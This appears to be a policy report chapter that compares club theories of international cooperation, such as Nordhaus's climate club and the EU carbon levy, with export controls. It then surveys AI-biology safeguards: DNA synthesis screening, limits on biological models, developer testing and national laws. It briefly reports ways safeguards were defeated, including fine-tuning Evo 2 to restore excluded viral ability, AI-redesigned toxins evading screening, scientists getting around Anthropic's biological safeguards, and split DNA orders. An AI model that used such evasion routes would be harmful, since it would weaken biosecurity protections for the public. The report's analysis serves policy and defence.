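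*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that a group which starts with its keenest members and admits others later will end up with stricter rules than one that starts with everybody. Suppose seven states vote on how strict a rule should be, and their preferences on a ten-point scale are 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9. If all seven vote, they set the rule at the middle preference, 4. If the three keenest start alone, they choose 8. The state that prefers 4 must then decide whether to accept 8 or stay out. If it joins, its vote lowers the rule only a little.

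Gilligan (2004) objected that real institutions often grew differently. The GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), admitted India in 1948 although India was one of the world's most protectionist states, and later let former colonies join easily. Gilligan also argued that a group need not choose between broad membership and deep cooperation if its members can accept different levels of commitment.

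### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, doubted that a voluntary group could become both large and demanding. His argument starts from free-riding. A country pays the full cost of cutting its own emissions, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. A country that considers only its own interest will set a carbon price (a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide) that reflects only the damage it suffers. In a world of ten equal countries, each would set its price at 10 per cent of the level best for all ten together. With countries of realistic sizes, the average price would be about 12 per cent of the best level.

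Two countries can both gain by setting a carbon price that counts the damage their emissions do to each other. But as a group grows, its joint price rises further above what each member would choose alone, so members have more reason to leave. Nordhaus found that when countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable.

His solution is a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how cleanly a product was made, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

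Suppose a state would spend $300 million a year on cutting emissions and avoid $100 million of climate damage at home, for a net cost of $200 million. Suppose also that each percentage point of tariff would cost it $60 million a year if all its export markets were in the club. It would stay out at a tariff of 3 per cent, which would cost it $180 million, but join at 4 per cent, which would cost it $240 million. If only half its markets were in the club, each point would cost it $30 million and the tariff would have to reach 7 per cent. Each new member therefore makes joining more attractive to the next.

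Nordhaus ran a model of 15 regions with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined the club at any carbon price.

| Carbon price per ton | Participation as the tariff rises |
|---|---|
| $12.50 | Full at low tariffs, about 2 per cent or more |
| $25 | Six regions stay out at 1 per cent; full at about 2 per cent or more |
| $50 | About three regions at 2 per cent; all but two at 6 per cent |
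| $100 | About four regions at 9 per cent; still not full at 10 per cent |

He also compared joining with staying out for the United States when the other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Much of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by taxing the countries still outside, and a smaller part comes from avoiding a $15.6 billion trade loss. The gain from taxing outsiders disappears once everyone has joined, but leaving is still unattractive. If the United States were outside a club of all the other regions, even a 2 per cent tariff would cost it about $10 billion a year.

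### Objections and the European carbon levy

The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would amend international trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, but the states most exposed to the tariff would have little reason to agree. A new club would therefore need to worry about retaliation, though one that already covered most world trade might not. China's rare-earth licensing, which followed American tariffs in April 2025, shows that a large economy can respond with something more damaging than a tariff of its own.

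Nordhaus accepts that his tariff would conflict with existing trade law, and he thinks it unwise to try to fit it into the current exceptions. He also warns that the risk to open trade could outweigh the benefit to the climate. These concessions make his model more useful as an explanation of free-riding than as a plan.

To make the club fairer, Nordhaus would exempt poor countries until they reach middle income. But his model has no payments between members, because some members could always get more by dividing the gains differently. If three members share $300 equally, two of them can agree to take $110 each and leave the third with $80. Without payments, countries that depend heavily on coal have to choose between expensive cuts and the tariff. In the model, South Africa joined in 45 per cent of the cases with a tariff, compared with 83 per cent for the EU. Nordhaus replies that every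 region, including South Africa, would prefer a club with a modest carbon price to no effective agreement, because each gains from the others' cuts. This is a fair point about the future, but it doesn't address who caused most of the past emissions.

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism is the nearest real test. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. It charges for the carbon emitted in making each product, a design that Nordhaus considered too weak to induce many countries to join. For example, such a levy hardly affects coal-fired power stations in the United States, which exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

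The levy gives other governments a reason to price carbon, because importers can deduct what a producer has paid at home. Suppose a Turkish mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the European price is €75. Once the levy is fully phased in, the importer owes €150 per tonne of steel. If Türkiye charges the mill €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, €60 stays in Türkiye and the importer owes Europe only €90. The EU recognises carbon pricing in Türkiye, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM, recognizes Turkey's*. The Chinese, South Korean and British carbon markets are older than the levy, so it cannot have created them, but it may have encouraged the newer Turkish and Indian schemes. Norway and Iceland will apply the levy from January 2027, as The Brussels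 Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* reported, but both already belonged to the EU's carbon market.

Producers can also respond to the levy without cutting their emissions. A company with several plants can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which Mondaq's *EU's CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) calls "resource shuffling". On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to measures against this and to extend the levy to 417 more processed goods from 2028. The levy's effect is still hard to judge, because importers don't start buying certificates for their 2026 goods until February 2027. Russia has already challenged the levy at the WTO.

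The G7's Climate Club shares its name with Nordhaus's proposal but lacks his penalty, a tariff on outsiders. Germany promoted the club while chairing the G7 in 2022, and it had 36 members when it fully launched in December 2023. Its members cooperate on cleaning up heavy industry but have no common carbon price. Stewart and colleagues would probably call it a coalition. Its size doesn't contradict Nordhaus, who expected groups without penalties to be either small or undemanding.

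### Which theories fit export controls

None of these theories explains all the routes by which export-control and nuclear rules have spread.

| Pathway | Closest theory | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply | Admission in stages | Existing members made the exception for India |
| Declarations of adherence | Pseudo-club | Very few states declared |
| China's control lists | Penalty on outsiders | China kept the lists after the American rewards ended |
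| American training and equipment | Victor's deals | Most partners never joined a club |
| Additional Protocol | Penalty on outsiders | Most adopters were not buying reactors |
| FATF listing | Penalty, with linkage | Members can be listed too |
| Copies of the EU list | Dominant actor | Governments copied largely for convenience |
| Resolution 1540 | None | The Security Council ordered it |
| Nuclear security pledges | Victor's reviewed pledges | States that had missed the summits hardly joined |

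Supplier clubs are weak clubs in the economic sense, since membership brings little privileged access to technology. Members mainly get information, some prestige and a say in the rules, so these groups look like pseudo-clubs. Green's finding about carbon standards fits them fairly well, since many more states have adopted the clubs' control lists than seriously enforce them.

Linkage has a better record. The FATF already had assessors, deadlines and public lists when it added proliferation sanctions to its standards in 2012, much as the Montreal Protocol already had a fund when its parties agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons. But the FATF's standards cover only a narrow part of non-proliferation. Publishing a pledge through the IAEA is a much weaker form of linkage, because the agency doesn't check whether states keep it.

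Victor's theory explains some of the hardest cases. India's 2008 waiver was a tailored deal with a state that would never have accepted the standard terms. The waiver also left Pakistan with a lasting grievance, a drawback that Victor tends to understate when he argues for flexibility. The nuclear security summits closely fit his account of reviewed pledges, since Ukraine met its uranium pledge just before the next summit and reporting weakened after the leaders stopped meeting.

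Admitting members in stages preserved the nuclear club's full-scope condition. Argentina, Brazil and China all joined after 1992 and had to accept it. But Downs and his colleagues' argument applies best when members decide by vote. Under consensus, every new member gets a veto, which may be one reason the club has never required the Additional Protocol for ordinary trade. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises a similar concern about the GATT and the WTO, which also work by consensus.

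The best evidence for careful admission is the Australia Group, which never admitted Russia and has updated its control lists more consistently than the other clubs since 2022. But stricter entry tests might not have helped the other clubs. The Soviet Union was a founder of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Moscow's conflict with the other members became as severe as it is now only decades later.

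### Taxing outsiders and refusing to sell to them

Members of a climate club share the cost of a public good, whereas members of a supplier club withhold goods. The problems they address overlap, since preventing the spread of weapons is also a public good, and an exporter that sells what others refuse to sell free-rides on their restraint. But the two kinds of club have penalties that work very differently.

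In Nordhaus's model, a country profits from punishing outsiders because a small tariff improves its terms of trade. A supplier that refuses to sell a reactor, however, loses the order, so it is always tempted to cheat. The Australia Group's no-undercut policy is meant to limit that temptation.

The harm from a tariff also depends on the club's share of trade, so a club with half of a country's markets causes about half the loss that a club with all of them would. A refusal to sell can harm a buyer far more than a 4 per cent tariff if the club's members are the only makers, but it does almost no harm if one other supplier is willing to sell, as China was to Pakistan.

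Another difference is that a climate club can hope everyone will join, while a supplier club wants every state to follow its rules but only a few to have a veto. A supplier club can therefore succeed without growing, so its membership count is a poor measure of how far its rules have spread.

One of Nordhaus's results also applies well to missile nonproliferation. In his model, participation fell as the carbon price rose. Similarly, far fewer states have adhered to the missile club's guidelines than have subscribed to the less demanding Hague Code.

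### Orders, copies and aid

Nordhaus begins from the principle that states must consent to international agreements. Resolution 1540 was an order that needed no new consent, because UN members had accepted the Security Council's authority when they joined. Nordhaus's theory doesn't account for such orders, but it helps explain why one without a penalty achieved so little in some countries.

The climate theories also do little to explain why governments copy a list without joining anything, as most foreign users of the EU list have done. These theories are meant to explain why states accept burdensome commitments, and copying a list imposes very little burden.

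Enforcement is much more expensive, and Nordhaus leaves it out by assuming that countries carry out the treaties they ratify. A carbon tax is easier for outsiders to check than the work of a licensing office, because they can compare it with published rates and receipts.

His model also leaves out aid, which the United States used widely. In the example above, a grant of $150 million a year would cut the net cost of complying to $50 million, and a 1 per cent tariff would then be enough. In practice, American aid has lowered the cost of passing an export control law more than the cost of enforcing one.

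## AI-biology safeguards and how far they reach, 2023–2026

Governments wrote the export rules for centrifuges and fermenters, but many of the safeguards on AI in biology came from companies and scientists, and most of these are still voluntary.

Two kinds of AI model cause concern. The first is a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which people might use to get step-by-step help with growing a virus. The second is a biological model, which someone might use to design a toxin that no database contains. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, from the INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, defines a biological AI model as one trained on biological data, such as genomes or protein structures, for tasks in the life sciences. In both cases a person still has to make the virus or toxin in a laboratory, which is why the oldest safeguard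 applies to DNA rather than software.

### Synthesis screening

Laboratories order custom DNA online from companies that build it one base at a time. In 2002 scientists reported making poliovirus this way, and by the middle of the decade private developers had written software to check orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Many of the larger DNA companies now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and follow its common protocol, comparing each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to make it.

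The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) set baseline standards for the industry, but companies were free to ignore them. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a firm that skips screening may win the order. Nuclear suppliers worried in 1971 that they would lose sales to one another in the same way.

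The US government first attached a penalty to buying DNA from suppliers that don't screen in April 2024. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which followed from President Biden's order on AI, made screening a condition of federal research money. Scientists with federal grants could buy DNA only from suppliers that vouched for their own screening. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, for example, is a web page on which the company "self-attests" to following the framework.

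On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* told scientists to wait for a new one, which they did for eighteen months. Meanwhile, a stricter standard in the old framework was due to start on 13 October 2026. It would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that the promised guidance had not appeared.

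The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026. Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant wants a gene of 900 bases. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the laboratory must use a certified supplier, which checks that the customer is genuine and screens the order with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. If the software flags the gene, the screening company reports the order to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve. The supplier must keep its records for at least eight years. If the laboratory buys from an uncertified firm, it can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

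The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the laboratory. A machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

This is much stronger than self-attestation, but it takes full effect only in October 2027 and binds only recipients of federal life-science funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), citing the journal Science, reports other gaps that biosecurity experts have found. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that suppliers need not screen pieces shorter than 50 bases, so a buyer could spread many short orders across several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about benchtop machines already in use, because the policy only encourages makers to offer trade-ins or buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening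 real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part.

Two bills would extend the screening duty to every gene synthesis provider. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department require providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate and House bills early that year.

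Mandatory synthesis screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies. The AI companies give up little by signing, because the DNA companies would do the work. The DNA companies' signatures are better evidence that the rule is workable, although these companies would also benefit if it bound their less careful rivals.

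It is hard to say how many suppliers screen today. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that their organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, hopes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent will correctly spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Presumably the industry has not yet met these targets. Sentinel Bio also wants bad actors to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Certification makes that harder to achieve, because grantees must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and anyone else could use the same information to work out which are not.

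AI may also weaken the screening. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in Science that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. Updated software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work, but this depended on the defenders knowing which design tools to test against.

### Restricting biological models and their training data

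A developer of a biological AI model can leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, or keep the model on its own computers and decide who may use it. EvolutionaryScale did both in 2024 with its protein model ESM3. It published a small version trained without viral sequences and offered larger ones only through its own service. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, published Evo 2, a model that can write DNA sequences. It had removed viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data.

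Leaving data out of training gives fairly little protection once a model's weights are public. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model or train it further. In late 2025 James Black and colleagues gave Evo 2 extra training on 110 viruses that infect humans. This restored some of the missing ability, including on related viruses that they had not used. Leaving data out also makes a model less useful for designing vaccines, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage to careless ones.

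No official body has written a standard for these safeguards, and each developer decides for itself. The research group Epoch AI found in early 2025 that only about 3 per cent of the more than 360 biological models it surveyed had any safeguards. Many of these models are small and probably harmless, so the figure overstates the gap, but it does show that developers do not routinely add safeguards.

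American law does not regulate the models themselves. In July 2026, the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research that applies when a scientist plans to make a dangerous organism designed on a computer. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including building the design software, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. INHR and CNAS go a little further, recommending that governments consider whether to limit open access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

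### Developers' tests of general models

Companies that build general-purpose models test them against thresholds they set themselves. A model reaches a typical threshold if it could give a person with basic training real help in making a known biological weapon, and a higher one if it could help make new weapons worse than anything in nature. Testers ask the model difficult laboratory questions, have specialists try to extract a workable plan, and sometimes compare how people perform with and without the model. If the model reaches a threshold, or the company can't rule that out, the company adds filters that block dangerous conversations and guards the weights more closely.

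At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a nonbinding promise to set and publish thresholds for severe risks. According to the Congressional Research Service, no federal law gives American agencies broad authority over AI. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including AI help with biological weapons, but the companies still choose their own thresholds.

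Outsiders can check little about AI-biology safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit research group, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first of its kind, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* noted. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a single method of defeating ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people it described as working scientists had got around its biological safeguards and its limits on use from certain regions. It did not claim that they meant harm, but a method that works for them would probably also work for someone who did.

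### The evidence on risk

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and co-authors, reports the best experiment so far. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic code.

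The main outcome was whether participants completed the core steps. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this outcome. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

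SecureBio and RAND reviewed the volunteers' conversations and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, according to another edition of Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. People often explain results like these by tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that a scientist can't learn from text. Developers can fix wrong advice, however, so the trial is less reassuring about later models than that explanation suggests.

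Developers' own findings are more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, could substantially help an already well-resourced group, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic set that threshold, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results, and it had both a product to sell and a reputation for caution to maintain.

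The trial doesn't show that 2026 models are safe in the hands of novices, and it provides no evidence about trained biologists, because none took part. Anthropic's finding doesn't show that anyone could finish a weapon with the model's help, since a convincing plan may still fail in the laboratory. A trial that repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models would settle much of the disagreement, but none seems to have been published.

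### Export controls and the Australia Group

The Australia Group has done little about AI so far. At its June 2026 meeting, members discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks". The chair also announced updates to the control lists without describing them. Neither the chair's statement nor the account by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026) mentions a new entry for AI models. The closest existing entry dates from 2021, when members agreed to control software for DNA synthesisers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data.

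The group has a standing forum for the subject, the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting. Brockmann explains that its experts may hesitate because an entry on a control list needs a measurable characteristic, and the characteristics of a young technology are still changing. The experts can define a DNA synthesiser by the length of the chains it builds, but nobody has agreed on a comparable number for a biological model. Governments may also prefer not to restrict a promising industry too early. Even with a good definition, the clubs' controls would miss much of the field, because they don't apply to information in the public domain, and anyone can download Evo 2.

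The United States tried to move faster on its own. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued two rules that no club had agreed on.

One rule, which took effect when the department published it on 16 January, required exporters to get a licence before sending certain laboratory equipment to China, among other places. It covered advanced flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells as they pass a laser, and certain mass spectrometers that analyse whole proteins. The department argued that these machines produce large amounts of high-quality biological data, which a rival could use to train AI models. But hospitals and drug companies use the same machines, and firms in Japan and Germany also make them. Because the Australia Group hasn't listed the machines, its no-undercut policy doesn't oblige those countries to consult Washington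 before allowing sales that American firms aren't allowed to make.

The other rule, usually known as the AI diffusion rule, mainly restricted exports of AI chips, but it also put model weights on the American control list for the first time. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called overly complex and harmful to innovation, and told officials not to enforce it. The announcement did not cover the equipment rule.

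The weights rule would have done little about biological models even if it had survived. The Arc Institute used about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Evo 2, roughly a fiftieth of the rule's threshold, and then published the weights. Biden's 2023 order on AI set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but developers who crossed it only had to report to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

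### The law in Europe and China

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines parallel work on screening in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The table compares the main jurisdictions.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Condition of federal research funding | Proposed law | Voluntary guidance of 2024 | General biosecurity law |
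| Limits on biological models | No specific law | No specific law | No specific law | No specific law |
| Developers' tests for biological risk | No federal duty; California requires a published framework | Required for the most powerful general models | Voluntary; a government institute tests some models | No specific duty |
| Export controls | Synthesisers and some other laboratory equipment; rule on weights abandoned | Synthesisers, through the common EU list | Synthesisers, through the national list | Own list of dual-use biological items |

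The European Union may end up with the broadest screening law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Biotech Act, would require suppliers to screen orders for certain high-risk products and report suspicious ones. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal also covers benchtop synthesisers and would set up an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models in biology. Unlike the American policy, the act would not be limited to publicly funded science.

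However, the act is mostly about helping European companies compete, and governments could still change the screening rules in negotiation. The bill was still in the legislative process in November 2026, according to Metro.cz's *Biotech Act*. Austria's federal states have warned against giving the Commission ever more powers, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026).

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons under the accompanying code of practice. A specialised model such as Evo 2 probably falls outside this duty, because the duty applies to general-purpose models and the Act presumes systemic risk only in those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

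China matters at least as much as Europe for DNA synthesis. It has about 34 per cent of the world's synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so a customer whom American firms refuse could try many Chinese ones. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers to register listed equipment and biological agents and forbids individuals to buy them, but it doesn't specify how DNA companies should screen orders. ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese AI models are worse at withholding dangerous biological information. Developers publish the weights of many of these models, which allows users to remove the safeguards.

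Some Chinese specialists want tighter rules. Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two Chinese policy groups endorsed the INHR/CNAS recommendations, alongside American, European and Indian organisations. The recommendations, which are not binding, are that governments adopt screening policies for DNA makers, their customers and the makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers, and make safety tests of high-risk models routine.

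## Which pathways could carry AI-biology safeguards

Synthesis screening could spread by several of the same routes as export controls. Safeguards on AI models are much less suited to those routes, partly because no government has a law specifically on biological AI models that others could copy.

### Copying a list and adhering to a club

Governments copied the EU's control list because the EU kept it up to date and they could use it unchanged. Export rules on DNA already meet that condition. In *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules in every place where they knew of DNA synthesis companies, including China, India, Singapore and South Africa. All these places control exports of genetic material from listed pathogens, and most use identical wording.

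However, these controls apply only at the border. Domestic lists in Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea don't explicitly include synthetic DNA, so a company there may need a licence to export a virus gene but not to sell it domestically. Alexanian and colleagues want governments to close this gap. A first step could be to copy France, whose domestic rules cover sequences of more than 800 bases from listed viruses.

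No comparable text exists for AI models. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* urges the Australia Group to prioritize AI. But if the group added an entry for AI models, governments that copied it would probably also copy the exemption for public information. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Schedule of Goods Subject to Control* (2025) copies that exemption.

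Adherence has attracted few states, mostly those that wanted something else, such as membership of a club or the EU. It may work better for companies. The new American screening policy calls certified DNA firms "Adherent Suppliers", and they gain customers whom uncertified rivals can't serve, which is a bigger benefit than any state got by writing to the Australia Group to declare its adherence.

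### Conditions of supply and purchase

A condition of supply works when the buyer has no other supplier. The American policy instead puts the requirement on buyers, who must refuse uncertified sellers. Hopkins argues that such requirements for access to the American market may spread screening through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. Alexanian and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: American grants also pay for research abroad, and foreign companies sell DNA to scientists with American grants.

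A Korean company that earned a third of its revenue from American universities would want certification, and once it had paid for screening software, it might as well check every order. But nothing requires it to, as NTI points out, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. A company that sells mainly within China has even less reason. The pressure therefore depends on market share, as it does in Nordhaus's climate club.

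AI developers can also set conditions on access to their tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes basing access on the tool's risk and on checks of who wants to use it. This can work as long as nobody can download an equally capable model.

Governments could instead require export licences. In December 2025, American lawmakers from both parties introduced bills that would require firms to get a licence before exporting digital sequences of synthetic DNA, according to Reuters' *Synthetic DNA Sequences Targeted for Export Controls* (2025). The sponsors wanted to protect advanced American research from foreign access. Other governments would have little reason to copy a rule with that purpose, and China could cite it as another restriction meant to hold back competitors.

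Export law can also obstruct safety work. According to an article in Lawfare, American companies risk breaking the law when they test models for biological dangers, because many of the best experts are foreign nationals and sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. The article recommends that the government clarify the existing rules and change some of them, which seems sensible before anyone adds new ones.

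### Aid, public lists and treaty clauses

American aid improved enforcement mainly where the government already had its own reason to enforce. Aid for screening should at least be cheaper than aid for customs services, because the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, gives away screening software, and the industry consortium's 34 members are in only nine countries. The larger expense is probably staff who can investigate a flagged order. For AI, the INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue recommends that each government name an agency as its technical contact on biological risks. Donors could help almost any government do this, but training in model testing matters mostly in the few countries that develop such models.

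The FATF's lists work because banks respond to them. No intergovernmental body grades countries on synthesis screening, and it is unclear who would respond if one did. A list of lax suppliers would also remove the uncertainty that Monrad and colleagues want bad actors to face. Assessors could avoid this by grading national laws and keeping companies' test results secret. But IBBIS already publishes a map of where suppliers are, how they screen and which policies apply to them.

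The EU's non-proliferation clause spread because partner countries wanted the rest of the agreements that contained it. The half of the clause with a clear penalty covers only obligations those countries already had. If the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that the treaty requires screening, the EU could argue that this half covers screening too. Otherwise screening would fall under the other half, which has no clear penalty. The EU seems never to have invoked even the stronger half.

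### Whether Resolution 1540 would cover a listed model

The Security Council could impose Resolution 1540 because all five permanent members supported it. A similar vote on AI is unlikely while the Council struggles even to appoint chairs for its committees. But the existing resolution might already cover some AI models. If the Australia Group listed a type of biological AI model, and that type counted as "related materials" under the resolution, every state would have to control it.

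On a broad reading, it would count. The resolution's footnote covers "technology" as well as materials and equipment, including items that could be used to design weapons. It refers to "multilateral treaties and arrangements" without limiting them to the lists of 2004. In 2016 and 2022 the Council called on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology. Alexanian and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that the resolution already covers synthetic DNA, because international law applies to new technologies unless it excludes them. Their argument is about DNA, not AI models, and two of the four work for IBBIS, which promotes screening.

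On a narrow reading of the resolution, a club of 42 states can't add to other states' duties by amending its own list. According to a WTO guide to export regulations, neither the resolution nor its committee endorses or requires any control list, and each state may choose its own. The footnote doesn't mention software, which the clubs list separately from technology. If the club's list exempted published model weights, no "arrangement" would cover them.

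An unpublished model could count, as the broad reading seems right to hold, because the footnote's test is whether an arrangement covers the item, not whether a particular state has copied the list. But the narrow reading is right that each state could decide how to control it. Kenya's *Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026*, now before parliament, covers software and technology and allows controls on unlisted items that raise weapons concerns. Kenya could pass it and claim to comply with the resolution without mentioning AI. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governments need a shared understanding of the risks AI creates for the resolution. Without one, it would be hard to show that Kenya's controls were not "appropriate".

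### Moving the rules to a universal body

Summit participants could hand their pledges to the IAEA because it already had staff, technical guidance and a way to publish commitments. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has only a small secretariat. Alexanian and colleagues propose that the convention's next review conference, due by the end of 2027, call on all parties to require screening by law, and that a forum of governments, companies and scientists then work out good practice.

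There is some agreement to build on. In 2012 the convention's parties agreed by consensus to support the benefits of gene synthesis while keeping its use peaceful. The Non-Aligned Movement accepted "a need to regulate" synthetic biology in a paper, provided the rules did not hamper science in developing countries. But Iran has warned against using new technology as a pretext for trade restrictions. One government can block a text, and the 2022 review conference ended without a final declaration.

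The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) may be an easier place to start. Its March 2024 standard on DNA synthesis advises all producers to screen sequences, and Hopkins recommends that American policy align with ISO standards. A company can follow such a standard without waiting for governments to negotiate an agreement, and a buyer in any country can require it in a contract.

### Defining a model

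Computing power would be a poor threshold for a control list, since Evo 2 fell far below the threshold in the abandoned American rule on model weights. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Pannu (2025) recommended letting CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, define the narrow group of biological models that pose risks to society. An agency could update its definition faster than a club that meets twice a year could. But a definition based on capabilities needs agreed tests, and a developer may not know until after training whether a new model meets it.

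Brockmann finds that many governments prefer outreach and catch-all controls to adding a young technology to control lists too soon. Catch-all controls avoid the need to define the technology, but they depend on information about the buyer's plans, which people don't have to give when they download a model.

### Software that copies freely

No government can recall the AI model Evo 2 now that it has been released. The best response is to control the physical items that someone would still need to make a biological weapon, such as fermenters, which governments can refuse to license.

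| Input | Reason to control it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from suppliers | A design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it | Buyers can split orders; AI can disguise sequences |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Makers can build in a lock | Laboratories already own unlocked machines |
| Reagents | Synthesis uses them up, so users must reorder | Many legitimate users and sellers |
| Computing | Training the largest models takes many chips | Biological models need far less, and running a published one needs less still |

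Synthetic DNA is the most promising of these pathways, because suppliers already handle every order and can screen it. Computing controls suit large general models better than biological ones. Pannu also wants the White House science office to write a framework for controlling biological data. Such a framework could limit what future models learn, but it wouldn't affect models already published.

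### Suppliers in rival states

The main obstacle for DNA synthesis screening is China, which has about a third of the world's synthesis providers and does not belong to the Australia Group. Even if every provider elsewhere screened its orders, about two-fifths of Chinese providers would also have to screen theirs to reach the 80 per cent of providers that Monrad and colleagues hope for by 2030.

ChinaTalk argues that neither Washington nor Beijing has a strong reason to oppose screening, since it places little burden on AI developers, and that it should be on the agenda of their talks on AI. Two non-governmental groups, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, have already issued a joint statement calling for mandatory screening of orders and customers, in line with each country's laws.

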